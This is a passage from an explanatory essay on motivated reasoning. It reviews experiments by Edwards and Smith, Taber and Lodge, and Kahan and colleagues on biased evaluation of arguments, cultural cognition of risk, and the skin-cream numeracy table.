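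Dawson and colleagues doubted that the successful students had learned any logic. They thought these students reacted with "this can't be right" and looked for an exception, without realizing that looking for exceptions is the correct method in general. The same students might well fail the version with letters and numbers a few minutes later. Dawson and colleagues also reported, from their other research, that people who want to reject a claim usually come to accept it if they scrutinize the evidence carefully and find it solid. A student who turned over the late-death card hoping to find her own score, and found the opposite score, would have one less reason to doubt the rule.

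## Timing and recording how people rate arguments

People who look for flaws in an argument need time to find them, and should have more objections to report afterwards. The enzyme experiments found signs of this when people received bad news about their health. Edwards and Smith looked for the same signs when people read arguments about moral and political issues on which they had held beliefs for years. Ten years later, Taber and Lodge took similar measurements using arguments from real campaigns. Both pairs of researchers told participants to judge the arguments fairly, but participants still favoured their own side.

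### Three accounts of what people retrieve from memory

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that it should end because innocent people may be executed. In Edwards and Smith's model, reading the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including her own belief. Because the argument conflicts with that belief, she then deliberately searches her memory for reasons to doubt its premise or conclusion. She might recall that courts hear many appeals, or that some murderers kill again. She combines what she finds with her other thoughts about the argument to judge its strength. If the argument had favoured the death penalty, she would have taken it more or less at face value, without deliberately searching her memory.

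One simpler explanation of the prior belief effect is that people on opposite sides know different things. A supporter of the death penalty would have mostly stored points in its favour, so she would remember those whatever she reads. Edwards and Smith also considered Kunda's idea that people search memory for support for the conclusion they favour. As they interpret it, the supporter would look for reasons to keep the death penalty whether she reads an argument for or against it, so she should search equally hard in both cases.

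All three accounts predict that most of what people recall will agree with what they already believe. Their predictions differ on how much people will recall and how long people will take.

| Account | Number of thoughts | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra search for refutations | More for incongruent arguments | Longer for incongruent arguments |
| Different stored beliefs | The same for both | No clear prediction |
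| Equal search for support | The same for both | The same for both |

### Fourteen short arguments

Edwards and Smith surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan and picked seven issues on which opinion was fairly evenly split. These were the death penalty, hitting children, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for minors' abortions, adoption by gay couples, death sentences for murderers under 16, and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read one argument for each side of each issue.

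Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. One of the death penalty arguments was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, so the penalty should be abolished. The other was that an executed person can never commit another crime, so the penalty should not be abolished. A computer recorded how long the students took to read each argument. They then rated its strength from 1 to 7, under instructions to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it. After rating all 14 arguments, they saw one conclusion from each issue again and had three minutes to write down their thoughts about it.

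On five issues, students with clear views rated the argument against their view as about half as strong as the argument for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing argument. Students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote more refutations of it than students who agreed did, and usually at least twice as many refutations as supporting points.

The other two issues, death sentences for under-16s and alcohol checks, showed no clear effect. Edwards and Smith suggested afterwards that these issues were less familiar, and the students did say they knew least about them. But the students rated their knowledge of gay adoption almost as low (2.50 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.48 for each of the other two), and they were clearly biased on that issue. They also felt no more strongly about the death penalty than about alcohol checks. Perhaps the bias disappears only when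 an issue is both unfamiliar and unemotional, but seven issues are too few to tell.

Students with moderate views also showed the bias. The correlation between their beliefs and how strong they judged an argument to be was in the expected direction for all 14 arguments, although only four correlations were statistically significant. Lord and colleagues could not have seen this in 1979 because they invited only committed supporters and opponents.

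The refutations do little to help decide between the three accounts, because a student who remembered only one side's points would also write refutations when she met the other side's conclusion. The total number of thoughts is more informative, but it was clearly higher for incongruent conclusions on only three issues: the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent. The students also wrote their lists after they had finished rating, so the lists show what they could say against a conclusion, which may differ from what they thought as they read the argument.

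The reading times are better evidence for an extra search, though familiarity could account for some of the difference. People hear their own side's arguments more often, and familiar arguments may be quicker to read. Edwards and Smith replied that they had chosen arguments familiar to students, and that longer reading times went with longer lists of thoughts. They also wrote that in their second experiment the gap in reading time was largest among students with strong feelings, but that experiment used paper booklets and did not time anyone.

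The ratings are also hard to interpret because the arguments on the two sides had different premises, and a reader may have found one premise more believable. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment that kept the text nearly constant. For each topic, the researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument containing the same inconsistent evidence. The two versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with different conclusions. Left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher, and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning one higher. Better facts on one side can't explain this, since both versions contained the same facts. But a reader who trusted only half of the inconsistent evidence might reasonably think that it supported one conclusion better.

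### Strong feelings and repeated objections

Edwards and Smith had asked students for distinct thoughts, but when they sorted the thoughts by theme, they noticed that some students had made the same objection twice. One student, rejecting the claim that gay couples should not adopt, wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much "monitoring and monetary support". On three of the seven issues, students repeated themselves somewhat more when they disagreed with the conclusion, though each of these differences fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

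Edwards and Smith suspected that strong feelings caused the repetition. They could not test this with their first group, because the students who felt most strongly about an issue also claimed to know the most about it. For the second experiment, they gave 212 students at Brown University 14 questions about the death penalty and invited back only those with moderate knowledge. The final group of 85 consisted of 46 opponents of the death penalty and 39 supporters. They all read the argument about executing innocent people, rated it and listed their thoughts.

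Supporters again rated the argument as much weaker than opponents did. They also listed more thoughts, an average of 5.2 compared with 3.5. Supporters with strong feelings rated the argument lower and wrote more refutations than other supporters did. Strong feelings had no such effect on opponents, who wrote about as many supporting points whether they felt strongly or not. Nearly all the extra repetition came from supporters with strong feelings.

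This has at least two possible explanations. Strong feelings may make people keep searching after they have run out of objections, so they start rewording the ones they have. Or people may be too worked up to notice that they are repeating themselves. Edwards and Smith could not tell which was right. They also suggested that people judge how well they have refuted an argument by how many objections they can produce. If so, someone who has phrased one good objection three ways may think she has three. Edwards and Smith argued that extra scrutiny of incongruent arguments is often rational, but they did not defend counting an objection more than once.

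The experiment used only one argument, so everyone who found it incongruent also supported the death penalty, and something else about supporters might explain the results. Edwards and Smith went back to their first experiment and found that, on most issues, neither side rated arguments lower overall or read them more slowly than the other. This check makes that explanation less likely for the ratings, but it does not cover the repeated objections.

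### Real campaign arguments and instructions to be fair

Taber and Lodge thought one-premise arguments were too mild. In their theory, biased reasoning starts with the feeling of like or dislike that a political name or issue brings up before a person has consciously thought about it. They therefore took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes stricter gun laws. They edited the arguments to similar length and difficulty. Students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University took part for course credit, 126 in the first study and 136 in the second.

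Each student rated eight arguments on one of the two issues, four for each side, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside, rate the arguments fairly and be as objective as possible, and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. This was meant to make them want to be accurate, as in the accuracy experiments that Kunda reviewed.

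The students still favoured their own side. Taber and Lodge combined each student's eight ratings into one score showing how strongly the student preferred the arguments in favour, then estimated how much this score rose as initial attitudes became more favourable. Both measures ran from 0 to 1. In the first study of affirmative action, the estimate was 0.42, so a student with the most favourable attitude possible would score 0.42 higher than one with the least favourable. If the students had been even-handed, the estimate would have been near zero. The other three estimates were between 0.33 and 0.47.

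The bias also seemed to depend on how much students knew about politics. Taber and Lodge measured that knowledge with 17 factual questions, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. The table compares the least and most knowledgeable thirds, with the number of students in brackets.

| | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first study | −0.23 (17) | 0.67 (24) |
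| Gun control, first study | 0.69 (20) | 0.63 (19) |
| Affirmative action, second study | 0.26 (20) | 0.51 (24) |
| Gun control, second study | 0.10 (24) | 0.48 (22) |

The most knowledgeable students were biased in all four comparisons. The least knowledgeable usually showed little sign of bias, but in the first study of gun control they were at least as biased as the most knowledgeable. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that, in direct tests, knowledge made a clear difference only for affirmative action.

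The instructions to be fair did not remove the bias, but they may have reduced it. Every student received them, so there was no comparison group to show how biased students would have been otherwise. The same is true of Edwards and Smith's reminders to separate an argument's strength from its conclusion. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair and are largely unaware of how much their attitudes influence them. A student who supports gun control may find two real flaws in an NRA argument and none in the reply to it. If she doesn't realize that she looked harder at the NRA argument, she won't know what to correct when told to be objective.

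### Longer reading times and more objections

Taber and Lodge timed students from when they opened an argument until they submitted a rating, so the times include choosing a rating as well as reading. On average, students spent one or two seconds longer on arguments that went against their views. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). If agreement had no effect on the time spent, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about 7% of such studies.

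The difference was greater among the more knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes, who took four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer over arguments against their views. The contrasts by knowledge (p = .002) and by strength of attitude (p = .038) are unlikely to be due to chance. Students who knew little and had weak attitudes spent longer on the arguments they agreed with. The small overall average therefore combines groups that behaved in opposite ways.

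In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments, two on each side, writing about ten thoughts in total. They commented far more on incongruent arguments than on congruent ones, and almost all of their comments on the incongruent arguments were critical. Some students brought up a new fact or questioned the source. Others just wrote that they disliked the argument or its conclusion, although Taber and Lodge had asked them to set their feelings aside. The most knowledgeable students wrote the most and were also the most one-sided.

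These students wrote about whole arguments, whereas the students in Edwards and Smith's first experiment wrote only about conclusions. Together with the reading times, the lists make it likely that the knowledgeable students used at least some of the extra seconds to find fault. This doesn't show that their objections were bad. The NRA and its opponents write to persuade, and a reader who knows the subject will probably notice what they have left out. Readers are biased in that they notice these omissions mainly in the other side's arguments.

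### Choosing whom to read

In a separate task, Taber and Lodge tested for confirmation bias in how students chose sources. The students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that made it, and could open eight of them. They knew which side each group was on. Taber and Lodge asked them to view the information even-handedly so that they could explain the issue to others.

Knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Less knowledgeable students chose more evenly. Students spent about two seconds longer on an opposing argument than on one from their own side, and for knowledgeable students the difference was more than five seconds.

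People sometimes prefer their own side's sources for reasons other than avoiding challenge. A student might trust the NRA more than its critics and expect to learn more from it. But favoring the NRA's material would prepare the student poorly to explain the controversy, since anyone who asks about it will want to know what both sides think.

### What a slope above 1 means

Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task by adding up students' answers to six questions. They fitted the straight line that best predicted students' final attitudes from their initial ones. If nobody changed, the line would have a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means differences between students shrank, and a slope above 1 means they grew.

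Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.268. The whole equation was:

final attitude = −0.148 + 1.268 × initial attitude

Attitudes run from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The equation predicts that a supporter who starts at 0.8 will end at about 0.87, and an opponent who starts at 0.2 will end at about 0.11. The gap between them grows by 27%, from 0.60 to 0.76. Someone who starts at about 0.55 should not change.

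The slope alone does not show that people moved in opposite directions. If the first number in the equation were 0 instead of −0.148, the supporter would go from 0.7 to 0.89 and the opponent from 0.2 to 0.25. Both would have become more favourable, but the gap between them would still have grown by 27%. This result counts as attitude polarization because the turning point falls near the middle of the scale.

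A slope above 1 is also unlikely to arise by chance. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, and those who give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which pulls slopes below 1. Measuring attitudes twice also avoids the problem with self-reports in the 1979 study.

The results for gun control are weaker. The most knowledgeable students had a slope of 1.15 after rating arguments and 1.22 after choosing them. Taber and Lodge count both as significant, but only by accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. On affirmative action, the least knowledgeable students also polarized after rating arguments, with a slope of 1.195.

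Taber and Lodge give most weight to the finding that students with the most biased ratings became more extreme, while those with the least biased ratings did not. This is what we would expect if biased ratings cause polarization. But the researchers did not assign anyone to be biased, and the students who were already most committed may have been the most likely both to rate arguments unfairly and to become more extreme.

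Polarization after the grid task is easier to explain, because many students had chosen to read mostly their own side's arguments and may simply have found them persuasive. Only the rating task gave everyone the same balanced set of arguments.

But the rating task, like the 1979 study, had no comparison group that read something else. Guess and Coppock, who had comparison groups, found no general movement away from the evidence. Their participants mostly read summaries of research, while Taber and Lodge's read arguments campaigners had written to persuade. The two projects differ in too many other ways for us to know whether this difference in reading material explains the different results.

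### Small groups, students and everyday politics

Most of the more interesting findings come from comparing thirds of the sample. In the ratings, each third contains 17 to 24 students, so two or three unusual people could noticeably change an estimate. Most students supported gun control, so the results for its opponents depend on even fewer people. Combining the two studies increased the size of the groups used to test polarization to around 40 students.

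The participants were also all students. Those in Taber and Lodge's studies were taking politics courses, so even the least knowledgeable third may have known more about politics than many adults do. The difference between thirds might be larger in the general population, or might follow a different pattern among people with little interest in politics.

The comparison also does not show that knowledge makes people biased, because people who can say how Congress overrides a veto probably also care more about politics. Edwards and Smith's second experiment suggests that caring matters in itself, since students with strong feelings were more biased even when everyone knew about the same amount. Later researchers used problems with correct answers to test a separate question, whether ability increases bias.

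Taber and Lodge rejected the awkward possibility that uninformed citizens are the fair-minded ones, because the less knowledgeable students held views just as extreme as the other students' views. They thought these students lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend their views, and would also have had trouble working out which policies served their preferences.

In *The Politics of Motivation* (2012), the political scientist James Druckman argued that Taber and Lodge's experiments may substantially overstate how much motivated reasoning occurs in politics, though he did not fault how they were run. Taber and Lodge had deliberately chosen contentious issues and arguments that would provoke strong feelings. This choice seems to matter, because in their own results students with weak attitudes showed little bias on affirmative action and did not polarize on either affirmative action or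 gun control. If most people have weak attitudes about most policies, studying these two issues will make them look more biased than they usually are.

Other features of the setting could have had the opposite effect. Outside a laboratory, nobody asks people to be even-handed before they read a campaign leaflet, and they can throw it away unread. Someone who does that with the other side's leaflets will write no hostile comments about them but may still end up with a one-sided view. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often people scrutinize arguments unfairly in daily life, but they are better evidence of what committed people do when they have to read an opposing argument.

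*The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments* (2009), a follow-up by Taber, Damon Cann and Simona Kucsova, partly addresses the worry that the original studies used only two famous controversies. It covered eight local and national issues and varied the format in which the arguments appeared. The results again strongly supported disconfirmation bias, and participants seemed unable to ignore their prior beliefs when they judged arguments. Finding the bias on local issues makes it less likely that it depends on slogans people have heard for years. But Taber also helped design the original studies, so this is not an independent replication, and reading arguments in an experiment still differs from coming across them in ordinary life.

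## Cultural values and disagreement about risk: nanotechnology, climate and expert opinion

Taber and Lodge's students already had opinions about gun control when they read the arguments. People usually have no opinion about a technology they have never heard of, but their values may still incline them to see it as safe or dangerous. Cultural cognition is the thesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor and the thesis's best-known proponent, thinks it explains why Americans disagree about both whether climate change is dangerous and what to do about it.

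### Douglas and Wildavsky's theory

The thesis comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that calling an activity dangerous also puts blame on the people who do it. If factories are poisoning a river, the government has a reason to restrict them. People who admire business therefore have a reason to resist the claim that factories are causing harm, and people who think business creates unfair inequality have a reason to welcome it. Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that disputes about risk are partly disputes about the ideal society.

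Early tests of the theory had a measurement problem. Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that researchers in the 1990s used a separate scale for each outlook, and some people scored high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory could not predict which risks these people would fear. Kahan and his collaborators instead use two scales, each running from one outlook to its opposite, so everyone has a single position on each.

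| Scale | Agreement moves a person toward the first end | Agreement moves a person toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism to communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." |

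The short version has six statements for each scale. Most of the research compares hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, because the theory predicts that these two groups will differ most about industry and technology. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is a rancher who resents government interference but expects his family and ranch hands to keep to their assigned roles. For risks connected with public health or sexual behaviour, the theory predicts that the main divide will be between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists.

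### Why fitting in might pay

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who starts to worry about climate change. Nothing he buys and no vote he casts will noticeably affect the climate, but if he talks about his worries, his coworkers may shun him. An English professor in Boston is in a similar position if she tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Since being wrong about the climate would have almost no effect on either of their lives, disagreeing with their friends could harm them much more. But if everyone forms beliefs in this way, the public may fail to agree about a danger they all face.

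Kahan thinks people are unconsciously motivated to hold the beliefs common in their group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. In Kunda's terms, their directional goal is to reach the group's position. In a blog post, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, denies that cultural cognition is a bias and calls it part of human rationality. Cultural cognition may serve the refinery worker's interests, but that is no reason to expect his beliefs about the climate to be accurate.

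This account leaves out an easier way for the refinery worker to keep his friends: he could say nothing about the climate at work, without changing what he believes. The 2012 survey also did not measure whether anyone feared losing friends. Kahan and colleagues say the explanation is provisional and needs experimental tests.

A survey of 1,800 Americans offers some indirect support. White men tend to rate all kinds of risks lower than women and minorities do. Kahan and his collaborators reasoned that if people protect their standing, white men with hierarchical values should most strongly resist claims about environmental danger, because their status often depends on positions in industry and government. In their data, the racial difference in environmental concern disappeared after they accounted for values, and the gender difference disappeared after they accounted for the extreme skepticism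 of white hierarchical men. The theory predicts this pattern, but a survey cannot show that a wish to protect their status caused these men's skepticism.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology means making and using materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s about 80% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. In polls, the few who knew about it mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks, so some commentators expected support to grow as more people learned about it. Kahan and colleagues tested this prediction in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

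In a study of roughly 1,850 people, researchers gave some participants balanced information about the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology and gave the others none, then asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Among people who had read nothing, an estimated 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians said yes. Among those who had read the information, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for how much people already knew.

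Unlike the 1979 death penalty study, this experiment had a comparison group, so it is much better evidence that the information itself divided people. It also suggests that people can show biased assimilation without an existing opinion to defend, since most participants had none about nanotechnology.

The result is hard to reconcile with Guess and Coppock's, whose participants moved in the same direction whatever their views. One possible reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Guess and Coppock asked whether executions deter murder, which is a matter of fact. Whether a technology's benefits outweigh its risks also depends on how much a person cares about each. Two readers could agree that nanotechnology will bring cheaper products and some pollution, and still give opposite answers. Kahan describes the resulting conflict as one over facts and not values, but this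 question does not separate the two.

The experiment also helped explain why people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it. They were less worried than others about nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease, the internet and private gun ownership, a pattern that learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused. Kahan and his colleagues found that people who were both hierarchical and individualistic were especially likely to say they knew about nanotechnology. The Cultural Cognition Project's summary, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, concludes that commentators had confused cause and effect, because people who favour technology are more likely to read about it.

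### Who counts as an expert?

People can't check most claims about risk for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. In a 2011 study, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted to read up on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. The friend had found a book and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

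The author always had excellent credentials. On nuclear waste he was Oliver Roberts, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, with a doctorate from Princeton. The researchers randomly varied only what he had written. Participants read an extract in which he argued either that burying the waste deep in bedrock was safe or that nobody could guarantee that the rock or the containers would hold.

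Participants were far more likely to call the author an expert when he took the position that suited their values, even though his credentials were identical whichever position he took. Kahan describes the difference as overwhelming, though his summary gives no percentages.

The researchers also asked a large representative sample of Americans what most scientists thought about the same three subjects. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave substantially different answers. Both groups also misjudged the position of the National Academy of Sciences on every issue where its reports went against their values. Kahan takes this as evidence that both sides care what scientists think but believe scientists agree with them.

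The experiment suggests how this could happen. Suppose eight scientists out of ten think that deep burial is safe, and a woman who dislikes nuclear power hears from all ten. If she takes both of the worried scientists seriously but only two of the other eight, she will remember an even split and might honestly report that scientists are divided.

Some of this may be reasonable. A reader with good grounds for thinking burial is dangerous can take an engineer's assurance that it is safe as a sign that the engineer is careless or has a conflict of interest. To find out whether participants went too far, the researchers would have had to know how confident each of them was beforehand, and why.

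### Science literacy and climate change

If people ignore climate change because they don't understand the science, those who know more science should worry more. They should also disagree less, because they would have less need to copy the opinions of people around them. Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions in a January 2010 survey of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 that tested their skill with numbers.

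Neither prediction held. Concern about climate change fell very slightly as science and numeracy scores rose (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, respectively). In another post, the Cultural Cognition Project calls this relationship trivial. The less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for the more concerned.

Differences in values were much larger, and the two groups' concern changed in opposite directions as their scores rose.

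| | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of climate risk | 3.15 | 7.4 |
| Correlation between combined test score and concern | −0.12 | 0.08 |

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people with more knowledge and skill are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest. This resembles Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable students were the most biased. Kahan and others later tested the idea by giving people a table of numbers to interpret.

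The polarizing impact mentioned in the paper's title is small. Test scores alone accounted for 1% of the variation in concern. Adding the two value scales raised this to 30%, and allowing the effect of values to depend on test scores raised it to 31%. The paper's test of that last step implies an improvement of only about 0.3 percentage points before rounding. The gap in concern is already wide among people who know little science. For people with moderately strong values of each kind, the model predicts a gap of about 4.7 points on the 0 to 10 scale if their test scores are one standard deviation below average, and about 5.6 points if they are one standard deviation above.

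The survey also can't show that learning science makes people's views diverge, because the researchers questioned each person only once. As with Taber and Lodge's students, those who score well may care more about politics.

On nuclear power, the gap between the groups again grew with test scores, but the coefficients imply that both groups were less worried at higher scores, with concern falling faster among hierarchical individualists. Test scores alone accounted for 9% of the variation in concern, and values added about 6 percentage points. In contrast to the climate change results, test scores predicted concern at least as well as values did.

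### Is this just political ideology?

Several statements on the scales could come from an ordinary political poll. Someone who wants less government and thinks equal rights have gone too far is probably conservative, so it's no surprise that he worries less about climate change. Critics can reasonably ask whether "cultural" values explain anything that political ideology doesn't.

Kahan and colleagues reply that their groups are not particularly partisan. The average hierarchical individualist in the 2012 paper was an independent who leaned Republican and called himself slightly conservative. The average egalitarian communitarian leaned Democratic and was slightly liberal. Yet these two groups differed more about climate change than conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats would be predicted to differ from the political measures alone.

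This shows that the scales predict concern better than party and self-described ideology do, but not that they measure something deeper. Many Americans who call themselves independent have firm views about government and equality, and twelve specific questions may just measure these views more accurately than asking people what they call themselves.

Measuring people's broad outlook also misses differences within a group. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that some conservatives strongly support action on climate change, so their ideology is a poor guide to the conclusions they want to reach. Asking people directly about climate change avoids this problem. But separate questions about guns, nuclear power and climate change would not explain why the same people so often disagree about all three.

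### Results outside the United States

Kahan and his collaborators developed their scales through interviews and surveys with Americans. Douglas told them that the statements had an American feel, especially those about hierarchy, which reflect the country's history of racial division. Researchers had found that earlier scales worked poorly when translated into languages such as Swedish and Portuguese, and Kahan suspects that his own would too.

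He doesn't think this counts against the theory. A Swede or a Brazilian may attach a different meaning to a statement about welfare cheats, so researchers need to write statements that suit each country. The issues that divide people can also differ. Hutmacher and colleagues note that gun regulation splits Americans by party but is much less contentious in many other countries. Kahan argues that people with a hierarchical outlook won't necessarily view guns the same way in England as in the United States, because guns have had a different history in the two countries.

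This is a sensible point about translation, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can change both the statements and the issues for each country, they may eventually find a combination that supports the theory almost anywhere. A convincing test abroad would require choosing the statements and predicting which risks will divide people before seeing the data.

### Wanting a conclusion or trusting different people

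Even if values predict beliefs about risk, people may not be trying to protect anything. In *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, Davies sets out an alternative explanation, in which people on the left and right reasonably reach different conclusions because they have different background beliefs.

For example, suppose two people start with even odds that nanotechnology is safe, then read an industry scientist who argues that it is and an environmental scientist who argues that it isn't. The first reader thinks industry scientists are usually honest and environmental scientists exaggerate. She gives the reassuring argument a likelihood ratio of 4 and the alarming one a ratio of 2/3, so her odds rise to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The second reader trusts the environmental scientist more. He gives the reassuring argument a ratio of 1.5 and the alarming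 one 1/4, and ends up at 27%. The same balanced information moved them in opposite directions, although neither prefers one answer to the other.

Another of Kahan's experiments helps with this problem. Participants read a newspaper article about a scientific panel that found that humans were causing dangerous global warming. In one version the panel recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other it recommended more nuclear power. Hierarchical and individualistic readers were more likely to accept the findings when the panel recommended nuclear power. The recommendation has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so these readers seem to have rejected the science because they disliked the policies it might lead to.

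Trust could still explain some of this. A reader who thinks most climate scientists are left-wing activists may see a panel that supports nuclear power as more independent, and so give its findings more weight. Kahan's research suggests that this kind of trust matters. He and his colleagues gave some of their 1,500 participants arguments about a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The arguments came from invented experts whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. The cultural groups disagreed more when each expert took the side people would expect, and less when the experts swapped sides.

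Kahan counts trust in like-minded experts as one of the ways cultural cognition works. But someone who can't evaluate a vaccine may follow experts who share her values simply because she thinks they are more likely to be right. That would produce the same pattern without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues think research on motivated reasoning in general has yet to settle whether a measured bias comes from a motive.

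The Cultural Cognition Project also argues that disagreement about climate change does not come from a general distrust of science, since most Americans in every cultural group hold scientists in high regard. This is good evidence against the claim that one side has rejected science altogether. It is weaker evidence against the trust explanation, because people can respect scientists in general and still distrust climate scientists.

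### Telling people that scientists agree

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues criticized Kahan in a comment called "Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma". Kahan and Carpenter's *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'* cites the National Academy of Sciences, which credits laboratory studies with discrediting the idea that political conflict comes from public ignorance of science. But information could help even if ignorance doesn't explain the whole conflict. People with different values might all be more concerned if they knew what scientists had found, even if they still disagreed.

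Van der Linden and his colleagues have proposed the gateway belief model, in which telling people that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree raises their estimate of that agreement. This makes them more likely to accept that climate change is real and worrying, and in turn to support action. Kahan objected that in their 2015 experiment the message had not significantly changed the most important beliefs. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), they replied that it had, and that a large-scale replication supported the model.

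The later steps of the model are harder to establish than the first. An experiment can show that a message changed how much agreement people perceived among scientists. It gives weaker evidence that this change then caused them to support action, because the researchers could not directly control each person's perception.

People who recognize only the experts they agree with may judge a statement about what scientists as a whole believe harshly and still move toward it, as Guess and Coppock's participants did with unwelcome studies. Hutmacher and colleagues cite several studies in which information changed motivated beliefs, particularly when it made a scientific consensus clear, though they add that giving people more information often has limited effects.

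## The skin-cream table: whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

The 2012 climate survey suggested that people who know science and are good with numbers might use these skills to defend their group's position, but a survey could not show them doing so. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, therefore gave people a small table of numbers that is easy to misread. People misread it more often when the wrong answer suited their politics, and other researchers have since found the same. The paper is better known for its claim that this bias was largest among the people who were best with numbers, which later tests have supported much less well.

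### How the table misleads

The problem describes a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes sometimes clear up or get worse on their own, so researchers give the cream to one group of patients but not to another, and count how many in each group are better or worse after two weeks. Kahan and colleagues used the same four counts for the cream and for guns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the counts, in an example about guns, as follows.

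| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts and conclude that the cream works. Some compare 223 with 75 and see that far more of the cream's users got better than got worse, but this ignores the patients who didn't use it. Others compare 223 with 107 and see that more people got better with the cream than without it, but this ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream.

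The right method is to compare the share of people who got better in each group. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who didn't use it. People who used the cream were therefore less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

In a second version, they swapped the column headings, so 75 of the 298 cream users got better (25%), compared with 21 of the 128 other patients (16%). The cream seems to help, although at first glance it looks harmful.

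Two more versions used the same numbers for a political question. In these, a city government is considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and researchers have counted how many cities with and without such a ban saw crime fall or rise over the next year. In one version, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, even though the ban looks like a success. The other version swapped the headings, so the cities with a ban did better even though the ban looks like a failure.

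Participants only had to say which result the numbers supported. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether cities that ban handguns differ from other cities in many other ways, though a criminologist would worry about that.

### What 1,111 Americans answered

The polling firm YouGov ran the experiment online in April and May 2013 with 1,111 American adults, each of whom saw one of the four versions. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking them through, and scored 3.7 on average. The researchers placed everyone on a single political scale, based on the party they identified with and how liberal or conservative they called themselves.

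Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options. On the skin cream, even those in the top half on numeracy were right 48% of the time, though the top tenth were right 75% of the time. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well. On guns, the top tenth were right 57% of the time.

Kahan and colleagues assumed that liberal Democrats would want the table to show that gun bans reduce crime, and that conservative Republicans would want it to show that bans increase crime. They estimated how likely each group was to read the same table correctly. Among people who got three answers right on the numeracy test, which is slightly below average, those whose side the table supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly. Among people who got seven right, which put them in the top tenth, the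 gap was 45 points. The difference between these gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with a difference as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

The next table shows where the difference comes from. It gives the estimated increase in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points, for someone who scores seven on the numeracy test instead of three.

| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer does not |
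|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

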